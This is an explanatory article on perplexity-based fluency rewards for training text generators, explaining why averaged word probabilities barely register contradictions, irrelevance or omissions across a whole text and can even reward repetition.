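# Perplexity-based fluency rewards and incoherence across a whole text

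## What fluency, coherence and perplexity mean

A perplexity-based fluency reward is a training signal for programs that write text. A separate language model, the scorer, computes how probable each word of the new text is in its context, and the reward rises with that probability. This gives developers an inexpensive automatic score that drops when a sentence is garbled. Over longer stretches of text, the score has two separate weaknesses. It changes little when well-formed sentences contradict one another or fail to develop a point, and it can reward text that is merely predictable, such as a phrase repeated many times. Both weaknesses arise because perplexity measures how predictable the words are.

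### From the next token to a whole text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), uses the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A good model puts much of its probability on continuations like "blue", "green" or "clear" and almost none on "refrigerator". The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so the model can raise one only by lowering others.

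The chain rule of probability turns these single predictions into a probability for the whole text. It multiplies the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact, but older models shortened the history to save computation. A bigram model looks only at the previous word. Using one built from questions people asked about restaurants in Berkeley, Jurafsky and Martin compute the probability of "I want English food" as 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.00003. The result is so small mainly because few people asked for English food, so the probability of "English" after "want" is only 0.0011. Grammar also affects the probability. A normal English sentence is far more probable than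 the same words in scrambled order, which is why people thought of using probability to measure fluency.

Raw probability makes a poor score, though, because every extra token multiplies in another number below 1 and long texts always lose to short ones. The remedy is to take logarithms and average. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability in context, so a certain token has surprisal 0 and a rare one has a high value. Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, use the mean surprisal over a stretch of text to compare passages of different lengths. Perplexity is the exponential of that mean:

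perplexity = exp(average surprisal per token) = P(w₁, …, wₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a text has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their surprisals in base 2 are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. Calculating it directly from the product of the probabilities, 1/64, gives the same result, since the cube root of 64 is 4. Natural logarithms also give 4, provided that the exponential uses base e.

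A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. If it instead gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, its perplexity on the text "red red red red blue" is 1.89.

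As the toy language shows, perplexity depends on the model as well as on the text. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that used no context had a perplexity of 962, the bigram model 170, and a model that used the previous two words 109. The classic use of perplexity is to compare models in this way on a fixed text written by people, and the model with the lowest perplexity predicts the text best. A fluency reward instead uses a fixed model to compare texts, so a low perplexity means only that a text is predictable for that model. Treating lower perplexity as better is safe when comparing models but needs an argument when comparing texts.

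### Fluency as a property of single sentences

People who evaluate machine-written text have long judged the quality of sentences separately from the quality of the whole. *Overview of DUC 2005* (Dang) describes a summarisation contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which assessors gave each summary five separate readability marks, for grammaticality, non-redundancy, referential clarity, focus, and structure and coherence. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a large comparison of summarisation systems and evaluation metrics, drew on the contest's guidelines to define fluency as "the quality of individual sentences" and coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences". To be coherent in this sense, a summary should build from sentence to sentence and not be a heap of related information. *SCALES* (2026) uses the fluency definition word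 for word in its instructions for rating summaries.

Papers define fluency differently. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) told its human raters that fluency meant only grammatical English, and that simple sentences were as good as complex ones. The fluency prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) asks whether a response is "grammatical, coherent, and natural to read", which combines fluency with coherence. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 300 papers to clarify such definitions. They also defined fluency as a quality of individual sentences, but their detailed definition adds "non-repetitive". Repetition is hard to assign to either fluency or coherence, because a word repeated three times in a row spoils its sentence, while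 a good sentence repeated four paragraphs later is a fault only in the text as a whole.

The narrow sense of fluency is the useful one here, because a text can have fluent sentences and still be incoherent. Most systems in the 2005 contest picked relevant sentences out of 25 to 50 newspaper articles and strung them together, usually without rewording. Journalists had written the sentences, so they were mostly grammatical already. According to Dang, the systems generally did well on grammaticality and non-redundancy and very poorly on structure and coherence. By contrast, the organisers' baseline scored well on structure and coherence too. It copied the first 250 words of the most recent article, so its sentences were also a journalist's but kept their original order.

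Fabbri and colleagues found the same gap in systems that compose their own sentences. One summary in their collection concerns a guardsman who slipped outside Buckingham Palace. It opens with the tourist who filmed the fall and continues "he lost his footing", so the tourist seems to be the one who fell. Three expert raters gave it an average of 4.7 out of 5 for fluency and 2.7 for coherence. Another summary of the same story ends a sentence with "camera camera camera" and averaged 1.7 for fluency and 3.3 for coherence, so either score can be the higher one. Across all the systems the experts rated, fluency barely distinguished most systems, with averages above 4.4 for all but two, while average coherence ranged from 2.28 to 4.18.

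### Local and macro-level coherence

Coherence also has levels. Local coherence concerns how a sentence connects with its neighbours. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, the lone ranger rides off into the sunset and then jumps on his horse. Each sentence is fine alone, but the passage only makes sense if the two events are swapped. *Centering* (Grosz, Joshi and Weinstein, 1995), which presents a theory of how speakers keep a listener's attention on one thing at a time, shows that a pronoun can also make a passage hard to follow. In its example, Terry wants Tony to go sailing and calls him at six in the morning. The next sentence begins "He was sick and furious". The reader takes "he" to be Terry, since the story has been about Terry so far, and has to backtrack on reaching "sick". Replacing "He" with "Tony" removes the problem.

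A text has macro-level coherence when all its parts fit together as a whole, with a sensible order, references that stay fixed, no contradictions, and a purpose carried through to the end. The distinction comes from psychology. Kintsch and van Dijk's *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (1978) describes a text's meaning at a local level, which consists of individual statements and the relations between them, and at a global level, which it calls the macrostructure. Readers form this global gist by dropping details that nothing later depends on, replacing a run of particulars with a general term, and merging steps into the larger event they belong to, as paying belongs to shopping. Kintsch and van Dijk argue that linking statements locally "is not sufficient", because something must also tie them to a common topic.

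Grosz and colleagues draw the line in terms of intentions. Local coherence holds among the utterances within one segment of a discourse, and global coherence holds between segments. The second kind depends on purpose: the speaker has an overall aim, each segment has an aim of its own, and the smaller aims have to serve the larger one. A third account, by the linguist Tanya Reinhart, appears in *CoheSentia* (2023), a benchmark for coherence in machine-written stories. It sets three conditions. Sentences must be formally connected, each must be logically consistent with those before it, and each must be relevant to the topic and the wider context. (Summarisation researchers use "consistency" differently, for agreement between a summary and its source. A story has no source to agree with, but it can still contradict itself.)

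The following invented paragraph satisfies the first of Reinhart's conditions and fails the other two:

> Marta sold her only bicycle in April to pay for a train ticket to Lisbon. Lisbon is famous for the old yellow trams that climb its hills. The last tram had already gone when she arrived, so her brother met her at the station with a flask of coffee. Coffee prices have risen sharply since the drought in Brazil. The next morning Marta rode her bicycle to work, as she had done every day that year. Being an only child, she was used to travelling alone. For all these reasons, the town library should open on Sundays.

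A copy editor who read these sentences one at a time, in random order, would find nothing to correct. Most adjacent sentences also connect smoothly, through shared topics such as Lisbon, trams and coffee. But sentences further apart contradict each other. Marta sells her only bicycle in the first sentence and rides it in the fifth, and she has a brother in the third but is an only child in the sixth. The coffee prices have nothing to do with the purpose of any other sentence, and the conclusion about the library depends on reasons the paragraph never gives. A reader cannot summarize the paragraph because it has no main point.

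This is why links between neighbouring sentences are weak evidence that a whole text is coherent. Kintsch and van Dijk treat a shared referent, such as the repeated "coffee" above, as the most convenient sign of coherence, but say it is neither necessary nor sufficient. *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation* (2018) likewise argues that a paragraph's intention stays unclear if its sentences are badly organised, however smoothly neighbouring sentences connect.

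Real generators produce milder versions of the Marta paragraph. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) prints samples from diffusion language models, which build up a passage by repeated refinement and don't have to write it from left to right. One sample sounds like an academic report but never explains the "two kinds of research" it introduces. Another reads like political journalism and has correct grammar, but it attributes a share of Labour's support to the Conservatives. These samples come from research systems, not the best chatbots of 2026, but they are the sort of output a developer wants to score automatically.

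### Training on a reward

A language model first learns to imitate human-written text through training that adjusts its parameters to make such text more probable. Reinforcement learning then changes what the model tends to write. The model being trained is called the policy because it chooses each token. Given a prompt, the policy draws tokens at random, one at a time, according to its own probabilities, adding each to the text until the sample is complete. A reward function maps the sample to a single number. An update rule then changes the parameters so that the tokens in high-scoring samples become more likely in their contexts and those in low-scoring samples less likely. This cycle repeats, often many thousands of times, and the average reward goes up.

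In the simplest version, the reward does not indicate which sentence earned it. The update strengthens every choice in a successful sample, whether or not that choice helped. The features that go with a high reward become clear only over many samples, and they may not be the ones the designer had in mind.

Designers seldom have a formula for what they want, so they use a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Some of the summarisers that Fabbri and colleagues compared were trained this way. One of them, Fast-abs-rl, was rewarded using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording appears in the same order in the machine's. Experts gave that system 4.50 for fluency and 2.38 for coherence, the second-lowest coherence score of any system. The systems also differed in design, so the comparison can't show that ROUGE-L caused the low score. But ROUGE-L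 was a poor guide to coherence. Its ranking of the systems had a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts' coherence ranking, against 0.26 for fluency, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

People use proxies for coherence because it is hard to measure directly. The expert raters disagreed most about coherence and relevance, even after a second round in which they reconsidered their outlying scores. Perplexity needs no raters and comes out the same every time, but its reputation comes from ranking models. Jurafsky and Martin note that, in that use, an improvement in perplexity usually goes along with better results in tasks such as speech recognition and translation but does not guarantee them, and they advise checking any gain on the real task. A reward depends on the proxy much more than a ranking does, because training searches for whatever text scores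 highest, including kinds of text that nobody considered when the correlation was found.

The effect of training depends on how the score falls short as a proxy. If the score hardly responds to contradiction, training does almost nothing to discourage it, and the Marta paragraph gets about the same reward as a sensible one. If the score rises with repetition, training encourages the policy to repeat itself, even if it seldom did so before.

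## How a fluency reward is built from word probabilities

A reward for content or style alone does not train a text generator to write grammatical sentences. In *The Summary Loop*, Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) trained a program to summarise news articles without showing it any human-written summaries. They blanked out the 15 most characteristic words of each article and had a second model fill in the blanks using the summary. The coverage reward was the share of blanks the model filled correctly, minus the share it could fill without any summary. A bare list of names and topics could score well. The blanked words did not include articles, pronouns or punctuation, so a summariser trained only on coverage has "no incentive to write in good English".

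Programs that rewrite a sentence in another style, for example by turning a positive restaurant review into a negative one, have the same gap in their rewards. A classifier can check the style and a count of shared words can check the content, but neither checks whether the new sentence reads well. Developers added a language model's probabilities to the reward to check fluency.

### From a sample to an update

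In each training step, the policy first writes a complete text. The scorer, whose parameters stay fixed, then computes the text's average surprisal and reverses the sign. A formula rescales the result to a range comparable with the other rewards, and the total reward, R, is a weighted sum of them all.

The update also needs the probabilities that the policy itself gave to the same tokens when it chose them. In its simplest form, training minimises

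loss = −(R − b) × Σ log P_policy(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here b is a baseline, the reward that counts as normal. If R is above b, raising the policy's probabilities for these tokens lowers the loss, so the update makes the text more likely; if R is below b, the update makes it less likely. Laban and colleagues set the baseline by having the summariser write a second summary of the same article, always choosing its most probable next word. A randomly sampled summary became more likely only if it scored higher than this second one. They froze the scorer and the coverage model because networks trained together could jointly learn to produce high scores without good summaries.

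### Three rewards from 2020 to 2022

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, used perplexity itself with a minus sign. Their program read passages from Wikipedia and wrote questions that required a reader to combine several facts. For a question of T tokens, the fluency reward was

R = −exp(−(1/T) Σ log P_scorer(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)) = −perplexity

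The baseline was −10, so training encouraged questions with a perplexity below 10 and discouraged those above 10. The scorer was BERT, a Google language model, tuned on the task's data. Two other rewards measured whether the question was relevant to the passage and whether a question-answering model could answer it confidently. In the combined reward, fluency had a weight of 0.2 and the other two had a weight of 1 each.

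Xie and colleagues also trained on each reward separately, and the fluency reward had a small effect. Training on it alone lowered perplexity by 1.48, raised the average human fluency rating from 3.98 to 4.07 out of 5, and cut the share of unreadable questions from 11.8% to 10.7%. The relevance reward improved fluency more, although it was not designed to. It raised the rating to 4.24 and cut unreadable questions to 4.4%.

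The fluency reward did little because it often disagreed with the raters. The faulty question "Dan Smith was born in what year? Dan Smith" received a high reward, while the same question about Kenji Mizoguchi, with his name also repeated at the end, received a low one. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the rarity of the name. A question asking in what year a music company "was born" also scored well, although the correct word is "founded".

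Laban and colleagues rescaled the log-probability so that most summaries scored between 0 and 1:

fluency(S) = 1 − (L(S) − L_low) / (L_high − L_low)

L(S) is the logarithm of the summary's perplexity, L_low is its value for ideal text, and L_high is the value at which the score reaches 0. Both limits have to suit the language model that does the scoring, here GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) tuned on news. If the limits were 2 and 6, for example, a summary with L(S) = 3 would score 0.75. The total reward was the fluency score plus five times the coverage score. On a standard set of news articles, the trained summariser averaged 0.404 for coverage and 0.627 for fluency, so fluency supplied about a quarter of the total.

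These two rewards did not prevent recurring faults in the summaries. At one point the summariser produced only sentences of the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filled with names from each article. Laban and colleagues therefore subtracted 2 points, about three times the average fluency score, when a summary followed such a template. They applied the same penalty when a summary repeated a three-word sequence or failed to end properly.

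They did not train a version without the fluency reward, so its contribution is unknown. The training curves for their ten-word summaries suggest that the reward mostly preserved fluency. In the first two days, the program learned to copy from the article, which earned high scores for both fluency and coverage. After that, coverage kept rising while fluency stayed roughly constant. The program's finished summaries scored slightly higher for fluency than human-written ones, at 0.627 against 0.612. But when the first author checked 200 of the program's summaries by hand, 18% contained an ungrammatical sentence, compared with 7% and 15% for two systems trained on human summaries.

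Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, gave every token a reward of its own. Their program changed the sentiment of Yelp reviews or the formality of online answers, one sentence at a time. The reward for token t was

rₜ = 2.0 × styleₜ + 1.0 × contentₜ + 0.5 × P_scorer(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The fluency term is the token's plain probability, so after weighting it lies between 0 and 0.5. A token also receives a style or content reward between −1 and 1, depending on its role in the sentence. The discount factor controls how much the rewards of later tokens count toward a token's own reward. Upadhyay and colleagues set it to 0, so if one word makes the rest of the sentence awkward, only the words after it lose reward.

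For the best starting model, human fluency ratings rose from 3.87 to 4.64 out of 5 on sentiment and from 3.17 to 4.40 on formality. No version left out the fluency term, so these gains reflect all three rewards together. Much of the benefit seems to come from rewarding each token directly. With a weaker starting model, this method raised sentiment fluency to 4.46. An older method, which estimated each token's value by sampling ways to finish the sentence, left it almost unchanged, at 3.68 compared with 3.67. Even with the fluency term, one model's rating fell from 4.67 to 3.52 as it learned to change the sentiment. That model had begun by copying its input, so its first outputs were sentences written by humans.

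Upadhyay and colleagues also measured perplexity with a different scorer, and the results did not match the raters' judgments of human writing. On the formality task, their program's sentences had a lower perplexity than sentences written by people (27.9 versus 91.9), but raters scored the human sentences higher for fluency (4.42 versus 4.10).

With the same scorer, negative perplexity and the rescaled logarithm would rank any set of texts identically but space them differently. A rise in perplexity from 10 to 20 lowers negative perplexity by 10, and a rise from 100 to 200 lowers it by 100, so a few garbled samples can dominate training. On the logarithmic scale, both rises lower the reward by the same amount because each doubles the perplexity. With plain probability, tokens with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 both add almost nothing to the reward, so it hardly distinguishes an unusual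 word from a nonsensical one, and most of the available reward goes to words that were already likely.

### Uses in 2026

Fluency rewards of this kind are still in use. Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, worked with a diffusion language model, in which a setting called guidance controls how strongly the prompt steers the text. Their policy is a small network that chooses among 13 guidance strengths as the text takes shape, while the language model itself stays unchanged. The fluency reward, based on GPT-2, is

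r = 1 − (perplexity − 1) / (maximum − 1), limited to between 0 and 1

The maximum perplexity is 120 for writing a sentence with ten given keywords, 300 for changing sentiment and 500 for shortening a sentence. A sample above the maximum gets a fluency reward of 0, so a badly garbled one can't outweigh the others. The fluency term makes up 30% to 60% of the total reward, depending on the task.

On the shortening task, the learned schedule lowered perplexity to 205.6, from 301.9 with the best constant setting, and raised the share of outputs of the right length from 76.0% to 92.8%. Perplexity was both the reward and the test, so the lower figure confirms that the training worked but is weak evidence that the sentences improved. The printed samples are more persuasive. With constant guidance and few refinement steps, a sentence about a sinking ship contains "flooding flooding flooding", and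 the learned schedules remove most such repetitions.

Other recent papers use perplexity to measure fluency without training on it. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) uses it to track how a model's sentences change as steering towards an author's style grows stronger. When the target style was *Don Quixote*, perplexity rose from 43.4 without steering to above 1,500 at a strength of 0.8, a kind of breakdown that perplexity detects well.

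*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) uses GPT-2 Large to check the fluency of 1,024-token samples from a generator rewarded for writing about politics or science. It pairs perplexity with a measure of word variety that does not depend on word order. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) divides a measure of variety in word pairs by the logarithm of perplexity, so repetitive text scores lower. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026), in *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, list perplexity among the ways to judge a transmitted message when the original is unavailable. Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Metrics and LLMs*, include perplexity in their standard set of text measures but note evidence that it is an unreliable sign of quality in many practical settings.

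### Choosing the scorer and dividing by length

The scorer determines what counts as fluent. Laban and colleagues tuned theirs on news so that the summariser would get a higher reward for text that resembled news. Even so, headlines written by journalists received very different scores: "Carlos Ghosn will appear in public for the first time since his arrest" scored 0.75, and "Henry's Monaco recruit giant Brazilian Naldo for relegation scrap" scored 0.16. The football headline is acceptable English for its readers, but its construction is less standard.

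A larger scorer can make the same kind of mistake. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) measured perplexity with the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo2-13B. Among the samples the paper discusses, the one with the highest perplexity was a well-formed text that used "carrot" in an unusual way, to describe a sound.

All of the reward formulas above keep increasing as a text becomes more predictable, even when it is already more predictable than human writing. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) tests models that rewrite machine-written text in a human style. The human reference text had a GPT-2 perplexity of 23.69, while the output of one model, Mistral-7B, had 9.03. With GPT-2 as the scorer, any of these rewards would be higher for the Mistral text.

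Dividing by length keeps long texts from scoring lower just because they are long, but it leaves a smaller bias against short ones. The first words of a text are hard to predict because they have little context, and they make up a larger share of a short text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* gives this as one reason why the shorter outputs of models trained to follow instructions had higher perplexity.

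### Scoring sentences alone or in context

For coherence, the most important choice is how much text the scorer is given. In the three rewards from 2020 to 2022, it was given the output but not the source. One of the Summary Loop's summaries reported that British couples were opting for religious weddings, when the article had said that such weddings were falling out of favour. This error could not affect the fluency score, which was computed without the article. In the hand check, 24% of the summaries contradicted their article.

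A designer can score each sentence of the output alone or given everything before it. If the scorer reads each sentence alone, order cannot affect the average, so the paragraph about Marta would keep its score if someone shuffled its sentences. Her bicycle ride would also get the same score as in a story where she had never sold the bicycle. A scorer that reads the whole paragraph can use the earlier sale when it predicts the ride.

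Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, a set of metrics for step-by-step reasoning, computed both versions with the same scorer, an untuned GPT-2 Large:

Perplexity-Step = 1 / (average of the perplexities of the steps, each scored alone)

Perplexity-Chain = 1 / (perplexity of all the steps, each token scored with everything before it)

A higher value is better for both scores. To test them, Golovneva and colleagues took correct chains of reasoning, damaged half of them in known ways, and checked whether the intact chains scored higher. They reported the result as Somers' D, which is 1 if every intact chain scores higher than every damaged one, 0 if the score does not separate them, and negative if the damaged chains tend to score higher.

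On ProofWriter, a collection of logic problems, shuffling the steps gave a D of 0.135 for Perplexity-Chain and −0.008 for Perplexity-Step. Context therefore made the score sensitive to the order of the steps, but only weakly. A D of 0.135 means that an intact chain scores higher than a randomly paired shuffled one about 57% of the time. On a set of algebra problems, the D for Perplexity-Chain was 0.021, too small to distinguish from chance. Negating one step of a ProofWriter chain gave a D of only 0.012.

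Perplexity-Chain was also weak on grammatical errors, which a fluency score should catch. Its D on ProofWriter was 0.112, while a classifier trained to judge grammar reached 0.788. Chains also differ in vocabulary and subject, and those differences probably affect perplexity more than one error does.

Scoring each step with the earlier text as context also favors repetition, because a second copy is easy to predict from the first. When Golovneva and colleagues duplicated a step, Perplexity-Chain tended to rate the damaged chains higher, with a D of −0.165 on ProofWriter and −0.690 on EQASC, a set of explanations for common-sense questions. Perplexity-Step tended to rate them lower on EQASC, with a D of 0.937, but it also rated chains lower when an irrelevant step was added (0.965) and higher when a step was missing (−0.953). It was probably responding to the number of steps rather than the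 repetition.

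## Why incoherence across a text barely changes its perplexity

Calling perplexity a local measure seems to contradict the chain rule, which says that the product of the token probabilities is the exact probability of the whole text. Nothing in the formula limits how much of the earlier text the scorer can use. An ideal scorer would use all of it, and its probabilities would match how people actually write. People seldom write that a woman rode the bicycle she sold four sentences earlier, so the ideal scorer would give "bicycle" a low probability in the fifth sentence about Marta. The paragraph would then be less probable than a version in which she kept the bicycle. If so, a good enough scorer would make a separate measure of coherence unnecessary.

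An ideal scorer would give an incoherent text a lower total probability, but fluency rewards don't use that total. Some score each sentence alone, and most divide the total surprisal by the number of tokens. All of them count surprisal only for words that appear in the text, and they score each word given what came before it, including any earlier mistakes. Each of these steps loses evidence of incoherence, and a better scorer would recover only some of it.

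### Scoring sentences alone

Suppose a text has m sentences and n tokens, and the scorer reads each sentence without the others. If s(Sᵢ) is the total surprisal of sentence i, then

log perplexity = (s(S₁) + s(S₂) + … + s(Sₘ)) / n

Shuffling the sentences in the paragraph about Marta would leave its score unchanged, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Replacing one of them with a sentence of the same length and surprisal from a cookery book would not change the reward either. Such a reward therefore does not train the policy to make its sentences fit together.

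A scorer that uses only a little of the earlier text has a milder form of the same problem. If it uses the previous 50 tokens, moving a 200-token passage can change the probabilities of at most 150 tokens: the first 50 of the passage, the 50 after its old position and the 50 after its new one. GPT-2 can use up to 1,024 tokens and recent models far more, so this limit matters less than it did. But a model that accepts a long text may still predict mostly from nearby words. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* argues that this can happen even when perplexity stays low on very long inputs. How much real scorers use distant text needs to be tested directly.

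### A few tokens in a long average

This example assumes that the scorer can read the whole text and uses it well. The first version of an invented text has 400 tokens with an average surprisal of 3 nats (the unit of surprisal with natural logarithms). In the second version, a contradiction adds 4 nats to each of five tokens. In the third, the second half repeats the first, and the copied tokens average 0.3 nats because they are easy to predict. The last column applies the Summary Loop's fluency formula, with the example limits of 2 and 6 from the previous section.

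| Text | Total surprisal | Average per token | Perplexity | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 1,200 | 3.00 | 20.1 | 0.75 |
| With a contradiction | 1,220 | 3.05 | 21.1 | 0.74 |
| Second half repeats the first | 660 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 1.09 |

The objection is right about the total, since twenty extra nats make the contradictory text about 485 million times less probable than the coherent one. But dividing those 20 nats by 400 raises the average by only 0.05 nats, which lowers the fluency score by about 0.01. The repetition changes the average by 1.35 nats, 27 times as much, and in the wrong direction.

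The reward still ranks the coherent version above the contradictory one when the two are otherwise identical, but the policy's samples in training differ in many other ways. If token log-probabilities vary independently around the mean with a standard deviation of 3 nats, word choice alone gives the average over a 400-token text a standard deviation of about 0.15 nats, three times the effect of the contradiction. In a 4,000-token text with the same five revealing words, the effect shrinks to 0.005 nats but the chance variation only to 0.047, so the contradiction becomes harder to detect as the text grows. Training on enough samples could in principle pick up an effect this small, but the policy will respond sooner to anything that changes the reward more.

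The example also assumes that the extra surprisal falls on the words that reveal the contradiction. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) tested this kind of assumption by checking whether differences in perplexity came from the tokens that carried the relevant meaning, such as the words that make a sentence ambiguous. The differences did not consistently come from those tokens. In an experiment on stereotypes, part of the difference came from the full stops, so perplexity can change in the expected direction for an irrelevant reason.

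### What follows a break, and what is missing

Perplexity depends far more on the number of abrupt changes in a text than on how much of the text they make incoherent, because each mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it. When Marta rides the bicycle she sold, "bicycle" may be improbable, but a next sentence in which she locks it outside her office would be quite ordinary. Similarly, if an essay on trams turns to coffee prices halfway through, the extra surprisal falls on the first few words about coffee, and the rest is as predictable as any other writing on coffee prices. If those first words were five tokens with 4 extra nats each, the perplexity would again be 21.1, although half the text would now be irrelevant.

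Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) produced real examples of this in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, a study of which worked solutions best teach a model to solve school mathematics problems. They took short solutions and inserted irrelevant steps from other problems before the final answer. They measured the solutions' perplexity under Google's Gemma-3 4B, then trained the model on them and tested it on new problems.

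| Irrelevant steps | Average length in tokens | Total surprisal | Perplexity | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 116 | 2.73 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 290 | 494 | 3.43 | 26.3% |
| 4 | 485 | 775 | 3.12 | 21.4% |
| 8 | 879 | 1,315 | 2.86 | 11.7% |

Two irrelevant steps raised perplexity, but further ones brought it back down while accuracy kept falling. With the smaller Gemma-3 1B as scorer, solutions with eight irrelevant steps had a lower perplexity than the clean ones, 4.01 against 4.89. This is probably because each inserted step is fluent mathematics on its own, and after several interruptions another one is no longer surprising. Total surprisal rises throughout, but mostly because the text gets longer, so it would be no better as a reward. Accuracy here measures how well the solutions teach, not how coherent a reader would find them. Still, the inserted steps have nothing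 to do with the problem, and perplexity hardly reflects that.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because a missing sentence has no surprisal. Suppose an article promises three reasons and stops after the second. An ideal scorer would assign a low probability to ending there, but this would affect only one token, the end-of-text marker. If the reward excludes that marker, or a length limit cut the text off, the score won't reflect the omission at all. A missing purpose may not make any token improbable. The paragraph about Marta moves from Lisbon to trams and from a flask of coffee to the price of coffee, as writers sometimes do. Until the library appears in the last sentence, no single word marks where the paragraph lost its purpose.

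### A proof that averaging can hide an error

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), Veličković, Barbero and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a model can get an answer wrong while its perplexity on the correct answer is almost perfect. In their task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and must then write out the same string, and a copy with even one wrong bit counts as wrong.

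The proof makes four assumptions. The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it, and it encodes positions with a method from a broad class that includes most of those in use. It always writes the symbol to which it assigns the highest probability. It never gives a symbol a probability below some tiny fixed floor, so no surprisal is infinite. Finally, there is an infinitely long string, α, whose first N bits the model copies correctly for every N, with high confidence in each bit.

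The main step uses a theorem that Pasten and colleagues published in 2025. Under this theorem, a Transformer of this kind gives almost the same output probabilities for two inputs if they have the same length, end in the same symbol, and differ in a small enough share of their positions. Taking the first N bits of α and flipping one of them gives a new string, β. The two strings differ in only one position out of N, and both inputs end in the stop symbol, so the theorem applies when N is large. Given β, the model produces nearly the same probabilities as for α, so it outputs α and gets the flipped bit wrong.

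The log-perplexity of the correct answer, β, is an average over N bits. All but one of these bits have almost the same surprisal as they would for α. The flipped bit has a high surprisal, but the floor limits it, and dividing by N makes its contribution vanish as the string grows. If the model copies α with complete certainty, then

log-perplexity(β) → 0 as N → ∞

although the model copies every one of these strings wrongly. For example, let the model give the flipped bit a probability of one in a million, which is a surprisal of 13.8 nats. In a string of 1,000 bits whose other bits it predicts with certainty, the average is 0.014 nats and the perplexity 1.014, where 1 is a perfect score. Veličković and colleagues also show that the training signal from β shrinks towards zero, so further training on average likelihood hardly corrects the mistake.

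The result was checked with a small Transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits and with Gemma 3 4B, which was only prompted to copy. The models were tested on two strings, one all zeros and the other all zeros except for a final 1. As the strings grew longer, the models' probabilities for the two strings became more alike, and so did the log-perplexities. The probability of copying the zeros generally stayed high, while the probability of writing the final 1 fell sharply. The Gemma results were noisy because the model has a vocabulary much larger than three symbols and counts poorly, so it sometimes tried to end the line or its answer too early.

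The theorem is about judging a model by its perplexity on a correct text, where the mistake is in what the model would have written instead. A fluency reward keeps the model fixed and judges the text. In both cases, one decisive token among N can move the mean by no more than its extra surprisal divided by N. Pasten's theorem also applies to a scorer. If two very long texts differ only in whether Marta "sold" or "kept" her bicycle, the scorer's later predictions will be almost the same for both, so her ride may cause no extra surprisal to dilute. This holds only for long enough texts, and the theorem does not specify the length needed for a given scorer. Good models can find a single fact among thousands of tokens, so the proof does not imply that a scorer would miss the sale within one paragraph.

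### Whether the logarithm is also at fault

Veličković and colleagues joined an existing dispute. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had asked why a model's perplexity on long documents is such a poor measure of how well it handles them. They considered whether the logarithmic score is flawed or most of the tokens in the average are irrelevant, and argued for the second explanation. The copying proof supports them because it depends almost entirely on averaging, but Veličković and colleagues hold that the logarithm is also at fault.

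Their argument uses a model that answers yes-or-no questions. It is right in a share a of cases and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c, so

log-perplexity = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

A model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.6 has a log-perplexity of 0.63. A model that is right 75% of the time with a confidence of 0.95 makes fewer mistakes but has a worse log-perplexity, 0.79. The logarithm penalises confident errors so heavily that they outweigh the gain in accuracy.

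Veličković and colleagues tested this by training a Transformer to tell whether a string contained an odd number of ones, saving a copy of it every 100 training steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so copies with lower perplexity were generally more accurate. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

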